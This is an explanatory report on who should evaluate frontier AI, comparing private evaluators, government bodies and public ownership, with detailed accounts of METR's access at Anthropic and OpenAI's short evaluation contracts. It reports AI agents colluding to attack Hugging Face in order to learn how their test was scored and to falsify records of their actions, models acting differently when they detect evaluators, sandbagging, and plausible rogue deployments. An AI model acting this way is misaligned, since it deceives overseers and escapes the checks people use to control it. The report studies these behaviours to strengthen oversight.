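# Who should evaluate frontier AI: private evaluators, government agencies or publicly owned developers

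## What evaluating frontier AI means, and six questions to ask of any evaluator

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies test their models to learn what the models can do and what harm they could cause. The companies mostly choose the tests themselves, run them, and decide how much of the results to publish. Many researchers, legislators and even heads of AI companies now want someone else to do part of this work, but they disagree about who should do it.

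The question became urgent in 2026, when AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. The AI company Hugging Face was among the victims, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, which describes the attacks. By the end of September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and leading developers had signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

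### What there is to test

An evaluation tests a model, or a company's safeguards, to find out what the model can do, what it tends to do and what risk follows. In one test of capability, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examined whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or the models likely to follow it within six months, could automate AI research or spread copies of themselves beyond human control. The study did not cover alignment, which is whether a model tends to do what its makers and users intend or pursues something else when it gets the chance.

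A later METR study covered both. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June summarizes a "Frontier Risk Report" on models used inside four companies. METR concluded that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Evaluators also test safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests and the defences against model theft. They can look at the company's conduct too, for instance whether managers follow the release rules they have announced. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against judging a company by one model tested in isolation, because harm can also come from models the company never releases.

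### Evaluation, verification, audit and investigation

News reports often use "auditing" for several kinds of outside checking. An evaluation starts from an open question, as METR's study of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did, while verification tests whether a claim is true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of verification, for which METR could compare the public text with a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

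In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company's claims and practices meet a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor finding that it has reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Their concept of a frontier AI audit combines evaluation with verification and requires deep access to non-public information. However, the journalist Jacek Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

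Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in her own name, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that it is too early to talk of auditing them. She wants outsiders to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and producing new evidence.

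An incident investigation starts from something that has already happened. METR conducted one after the Hugging Face attack and published its findings and a description of its methods, but not the prompts it used.

### Why outsiders at all

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but it also makes money from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues write that this can put pressure on a company's safety staff to narrow a test or to approve a model early to meet its launch date. They also describe groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. Two government testing bodies outside the companies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have already found safety problems before release that developers then addressed.

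Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that companies shouldn't simply publish everything and let the world judge, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic proposes instead to show a few evaluators a great deal of information and let them report their reasoned conclusions. The public would then have to trust those evaluators. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable but wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own view.

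Not all outside evaluators serve as a check on the company, though. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists providing extra expertise and staff during busy periods of testing as one use of third parties. This help may greatly improve a company's tests while leaving the company as the only judge of the results.

### Why the work is hard

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that measure what their designers want, even with goodwill on all sides. People use models in ways nobody foresaw, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

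Companies use some frontier models only internally, for example to speed up their own research. METR notes that the dangers of automated research or of runaway copies can arise before a model's public release. Pre-deployment testing, which takes place before release to customers, may therefore come too late for these dangers. Outsiders with access only to the public product cannot study them.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko, the models tended to answer supposed employees of AI companies more cautiously, and with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce,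 says newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not suspect a test. Steinhardt doubts that reading random conversations would reveal new problems before they do harm. A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Good behaviour in a test may be no more reliable because, as Cotra points out, a company's training may have taught the model only to do well on tests of good behaviour.

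Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates a model by how long a human would need for the tasks it can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says the horizon doubled every four months on the original chart. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so a test whose longest tasks are eight times too long for today's models would be nearly useless twelve months later. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, and the rest of its title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR is also short of staff, and its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,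 warns that it may measure a new model late or skip it. METR cannot yet hand the work to the models either. When it asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Errors in testing can make a model look more or less capable than it is. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that testers favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that models do much worse at the messier work inside real companies. If he is right, such tests exaggerate what models can do in practice. Sandbagging would have the opposite effect, and an evaluator cannot tell from a single score which error is larger.

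### How much the evaluator may see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term.

Most outside assessments rest on public information and public products. For assessments that go further, Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much an auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level the auditor has mainly "black-box" access, which means it sends the model questions and reads the answers. "Gray-box" access shows the auditor part of the system's inner workings, and "white-box" access shows all of them, including the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves.

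| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | What may escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
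| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff across departments | Sloppy safety work; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal communications about safety; any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
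| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across hardware and software; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues. In January 2026 they regarded AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at the time and AAL-4 was infeasible. The large step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because an auditor at AAL-2 still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it.

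The scheme comes from people with a stake in it. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the paper as the founding framework of AVERI, the auditing organization launched under him that same month. Several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Transluce. This does not make the levels wrong, but other people might have set a different minimum. Auditors also need access to more than files. Chiodo says that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need to talk to people.

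### Capture and accountability

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, and money is the familiar cause. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI auditing could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

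Dependence on access can do similar damage even when the company pays no fee, because an evaluator that a company shuts out has nothing left to evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". This pressure varies in strength. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood, another safety research group, writes that losing official relations with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the group's existence.

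Hiring can also compromise an evaluator's independence, since evaluators and developers want the same specialists. During METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic, the company offered one of the study's co-authors a job. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the co-author declined, and that METR has since changed its rules to require recusal after such an offer. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Friends who read the same things and worry about the same dangers may come to share an outlook and its blind spots. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, considers seating evaluators among a company's employees a recipe for "cultural capture".

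Government evaluators are exposed to political pressure too. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An agency's superiors in such an administration might not welcome bad news about a leading company.

Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences. An evaluator may be free of every pressure just described and still answer to nobody. Publishing the evidence helps, because other scientists can then judge the evaluator's work. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to assess the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. But readers cannot impose penalties, so Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors"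 with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Governments also face demands for accountability. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* urged President Trump to publish the framework under which federal officials review frontier models, and objected to a confidential process.

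### Three families of proposal and six questions

Proposals for who should evaluate frontier AI fall into three families. Some rely on private evaluators: a nonprofit whose staff work inside the company, a commercial auditing firm, or an independent verification organization, a private body that checks developers under publicly recognized rules. Others rely on government bodies with technical staff, which may be able to test only what companies agree to show them or may have legal power to demand access and hold back a model. The most far-reaching proposals would change who owns the developer. A state could take an equity stake (a share of the company, with or without votes and board seats) or nationalize the company, taking over both ownership and control.

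Six questions make it possible to compare arrangements as different as these.

1. Who chooses the evaluator? Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own, which worries experts cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). A company that is free to choose can pass over a severe examiner.

2. Who pays? The money can come from the company under examination, from donors or from taxpayers. Siegel-Singh would have companies and governments pay into a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed.

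3. What may the evaluator see? The assurance levels give a scale for the answer, from a model's replies up to the company's internal records. It also matters whether staff may speak to the evaluator in private.

4. Who decides what the public may read? Wide access does not settle this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic opened extensive internal data to the evaluators and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the company had made cuts.

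5. Who can stop a model? An evaluator may find a serious danger and have no power to delay the release. That power may lie with the company's managers, a regulator or a controlling owner, and it matters whether they must act on what the evaluator finds.

6. Who holds the evaluator to account? A private evaluator might answer to an accrediting body and a government agency to a legislature. Where the state owns the developer, the evaluator and the company may both answer to the same minister.

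## A nonprofit inside the company: METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the clearest case so far of a private nonprofit examining a frontier developer from within. METR reached this position in stages, and the terms for its access and publishing changed at nearly every stage.

### From informal pilots to a joint risk report

METR started as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organization, and it took its present name that December. By then it had tested GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and some people had begun to think of it as the AI companies' auditor.

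METR rejected that description. It wrote that it had not audited either model and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It worked under confidentiality agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. Its access was also too limited for a proper test. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and did not let METR fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further for a particular purpose, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. METR said its priority was the science of evaluation, meaning test procedures that a government, a company's own staff or another outside body could use.

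Since then METR has worked mostly with developers' cooperation. Its website lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and 12 of them came from partnerships with developers. The other three are about the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

METR also began to review Anthropic's own risk assessments. An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could see what would be withheld from the public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Outside reviewers can evidently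 get a company to revise a document even when they have no power over it.

METR's most ambitious exercise before the autumn of 2026 assessed how four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) used AI internally, rather than assessing a single model before its release. The resulting report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

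METR sorted the evidence by means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It considered small rogue deployments plausible, but found that agents could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months. Some of the evidence came from a separate project, started by an Anthropic employee, in which one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

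METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. This time, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits after receiving their comments.

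The companies kept other ways to protect themselves, though, and METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave without public notice until it approved its information for the report, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned such cuts only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed a number of interesting details without noting the removal.

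METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgment. That need was one reason for the silent exit and for METR's reluctance to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to make these concessions.

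### Amodei's pledge and the October terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that recent advances came mainly from recursive self-improvement, which he defined as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also proposed placing external evaluators inside the leading laboratories and, ETV Bharat reported, named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea.

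Who would control what the evaluators published was still unsettled. Reuters reported in the week of the announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets. Part of the difficulty is that a fact about how a company trains its models may be both valuable to a rival and essential for judging the danger. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed its own terms, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and would let the evaluator disclose redactions and limits on access.

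Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day, with three tiers of evaluator.

| Tier | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier |

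METR is alone in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This does not guarantee that an employee may speak to METR in private.

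Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, which UA.News lists as the same three kinds of information that METR cannot access. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it considers the redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier but has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. An independent opinion would be useful here. According to a blog post about the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic has said it will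 consider wider access and publication rights for SecureBio after the review. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face and working with Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns.

### The assessment of November 2026

On 5 November, three weeks after this announcement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, said the company and METR had started this work earlier in the year, separately from the embedded arrangement. The terms also differed, in that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment.

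uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), a German translation of the assessment's opening pages, gives the dates as 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon end it.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), quotes METR's summary of its access to information at Anthropic. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, its records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and figures for headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. It interviewed key staff about 15 times, and the agreed scope of the interviews was wide but excluded particularly sensitive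 topics. Anthropic refused a few requests.

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed knew the most at the company about measuring this acceleration. They collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. Such help saves an outside evaluator months, but it also meant that Anthropic's own specialists shaped much of what METR saw. METR called its pipeline of information "relatively narrow" (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026).

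The main figure in the public version comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On that basis, METR wrote that Anthropic had made roughly two years of historical progress in one.

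METR's overall judgment was more cautious than this interval. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in fitting the index, and METR also had to consider whether the index measures the right thing.

Unreleased models, which no outsider could have tested through Anthropic's products, made a large difference to the result. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. According to thezvi, someone with only the public models could argue that capability jumped once, at the model called Mythos, and that the pace otherwise didn't change. He says the internal models rule out that reading and raise the estimated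 acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR had less evidence about the cause of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute with confidence and judged that AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Some of the support came from informal polls and interviews, in which users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Capabilities had improved only about twice as fast. Either the employees overestimate their gains or other steps in the research slow the whole company down, and METR called such reports hard to interpret.

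Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant. It could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but the researchers described "signs of life". METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

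The estimate could be too high or too low. In the passages that uncutnews.ch translates, METR warns that the AECI favours tasks whose results a computer can check, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index had at times underestimated the models' effect in the real world. METR's staff disagreed about the figure, but most of those who worked on the project put it at about two.

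On the same day, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. The review judged that catastrophic risk was low and that an early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. These findings are compatible because such a threshold should be crossed before the danger is serious. According to ETV Bharat, METR also wrote that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

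In August Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It rated the risk from automated research as "low", although ai.rud.is thought Anthropic seemed less confident of this than in its previous report, partly because the models had outgrown the company's best tests. By late September Anthropic estimated that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, thezvi writes. These figures don't all measure the same thing, since research can move faster without benchmark scores rising in proportion. Ajeya Cotra went further than METR's review. After comparing the November assessment with Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

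### What the public could not check

The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

McCandlish accepted that the cuts make it harder for others to check METR's work. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he defended them by saying that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR is worried about. He also stressed that METR had been completely free to form its conclusions, many of which matched his own, and said that Anthropic was still weighing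 the trade-off.

The second ground is serious. If Anthropic has found a method that doubles the pace of progress, publishing it would help every competitor. But an outsider cannot tell which cuts serve safety and which serve business, because both reasons apply to the same facts. Anthropic also had more reason than usual to guard its methods that month, because it was preparing to go public in what could be the largest share offering ever.

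The cuts may have mattered more because the hidden evidence was unclear. METR wrote that much of it allowed several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to make sense of it as a whole. Other scientists could have helped interpret it. METR criticizes the outcome because it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

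Thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all. He suggests that Congress should want to see the full text, and endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. With the full text, Congress could check METR's reasoning without making Anthropic's methods public.

The report might have been fuller under the October terms. If the categories that UA.News lists are complete, Anthropic could no longer cut a finding just because it would help a competitor. Evidence about headcount or spending on agents, for example, would not obviously fall under customer data, legal privilege or model architecture. How much fuller would depend largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture" and how often METR objects in public.

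### Money, numbers and a shared outlook

METR depends on donations and accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of a model. METR also uses these for research and engineering, so they have some value to it beyond the evaluations. Donors provide far more. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, which would cover even the most demanding audits in Brundage and colleagues' scheme for years. Losing one developer's goodwill would therefore threaten METR's access but hardly its finances.

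Money does not solve the problem of the team's size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026). Krell welcomed the arrangement but expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks something will go unreviewed. He wants Anthropic to add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the news the best he had seen all week and hoped other developers would follow.

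METR's record partly supports both men. One person found several vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks, so a small team can find problems the company has missed, but it cannot show that nothing else is wrong. Krell makes the same point using the example of security audits, in which two people find real problems, but only in the areas they have time to examine.

More evaluators would also mean more people who hold a company's secrets. In August, METR disclosed that it had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer still has some reason to limit what it shares with outside evaluators.

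The company's choice of evaluator is harder to defend. Anthropic wants evaluators to be competent and independent, which according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* (2026) means, for example, that they hold no shares in the developer and receive no funding from it. These conditions exclude evaluators with an obvious financial interest, but Anthropic still chooses among the rest. In METR's favour, it had publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reporting, and the company later widened METR's access. That may be due more to Anthropic's present managers than to the arrangement, which would give METR little protection under less tolerant ones.

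Other critics doubt that METR is independent in outlook. They point to its roots in effective altruism, a movement about how to do the most good, many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister.

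These ties could distort METR's work in two opposite ways. METR might trust Anthropic because the company's founders share its fears, or it might see signs of runaway progress because it expects them. The November documents offer some evidence against both. METR contradicted Anthropic's public account of its acceleration, and METR's staff had thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research brings diminishing returns and progress had depended on ever more compute.

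A shared outlook can still influence which questions evaluators ask. METR's exercises at Anthropic have dealt with sabotage, loss of control and automated research, which are also prominent in Anthropic's own risk reports. An evaluator from another background might have started with harm to customers or the concentration of power. Adding evaluators with different interests, as Anthropic has begun to do with SecureBio, would help, but only if they too may publish their findings.

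### The six answers

METR has worked at Anthropic on three different sets of terms in 2026, and the answers to the six questions vary accordingly.

| Question | Pilot, February–March | Acceleration assessment, August–October | Embedded team, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | METR ran the exercise; each company decided whether to join and stay | Anthropic invited METR | Anthropic |
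| Who pays? | METR's donors; companies give access and tokens | The same | The same, with hardware and offices from Anthropic |
| What may it see? | Internal models with their chains of thought; information on use and monitoring | Internal scores, research and compute data; about 15 interviews | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with three exclusions |
| Who decides what is published? | METR, but companies approve any non-public information | METR for its main conclusions; Anthropic may cut any non-public information | METR, subject to narrow redactions it may contest |
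| Who can stop a model? | Each company | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who holds the evaluator to account? | METR's board and donors, and its readers | The same, though readers lack most of the key evidence | The same |

METR gained most on publication. It used to need approval for certain reports, and now it has a right to publish and to dispute the cuts. The last two rows barely change. METR can tell Anthropic, and now the public, that a model is dangerous, but the company still decides whether to delay or withdraw it. When METR found the August report too mild, Anthropic promised its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its scaling policy and what new safety measures it will take.

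No outside body accredits METR or inspects its work. Readers' main safeguard is METR's voluntary openness about its own compromises, including the silent exit and the unflattering claims it dropped.

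## OpenAI's short contracts with four outside evaluators

OpenAI has given outside groups narrower assignments than METR's at Anthropic. Each group works within a question, a period and a set of data agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI already did this in the summer of 2026, when three outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and agreed to an outside investigation eight days later.

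Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the dates to be covered. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. METR had argued for a much broader kind of investigation that would also look for root causes, and The Decoder reports that METR thought this could take weeks or months.

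The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

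METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. Three people could not read so much text in six days, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

The outside evaluators independently reconstructed what the agents had done and why. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was scored rather than to steal the answers. They also found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI drew partly on their report when it wrote its own, but the evaluators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

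OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cuts they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. For example, OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, while their private report had over a hundred. As in METR's pilot with four companies, the wish to keep developers cooperative influenced drafting and redaction.

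Other work at OpenAI that summer came with stricter terms. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what OpenAI had cut from the summary.

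### Altman's pledge and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September, the day Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would have them too. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes him as promising them "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes common terms for independent evaluation, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce and Charles Foster of METR, all in a personal capacity. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

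1. Independence. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Several viewpoints. Each company embeds more than one organization, covering a range of risks, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Transparency. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety.
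4. Protection from retaliation. A company may not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, for instance with lawsuits, and their funding should survive such findings.
5. Access. Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, apart from data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can talk candidly with relevant staff one to one.

The letter gives the AEF-1 standard, a set of terms for evaluations, as an example of how to write such conditions down. Early adopters include Transluce, SecureBio and METR, which used the standard in its Frontier Risk Report.

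### Three dismissals in October

Before OpenAI announced any contracts, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

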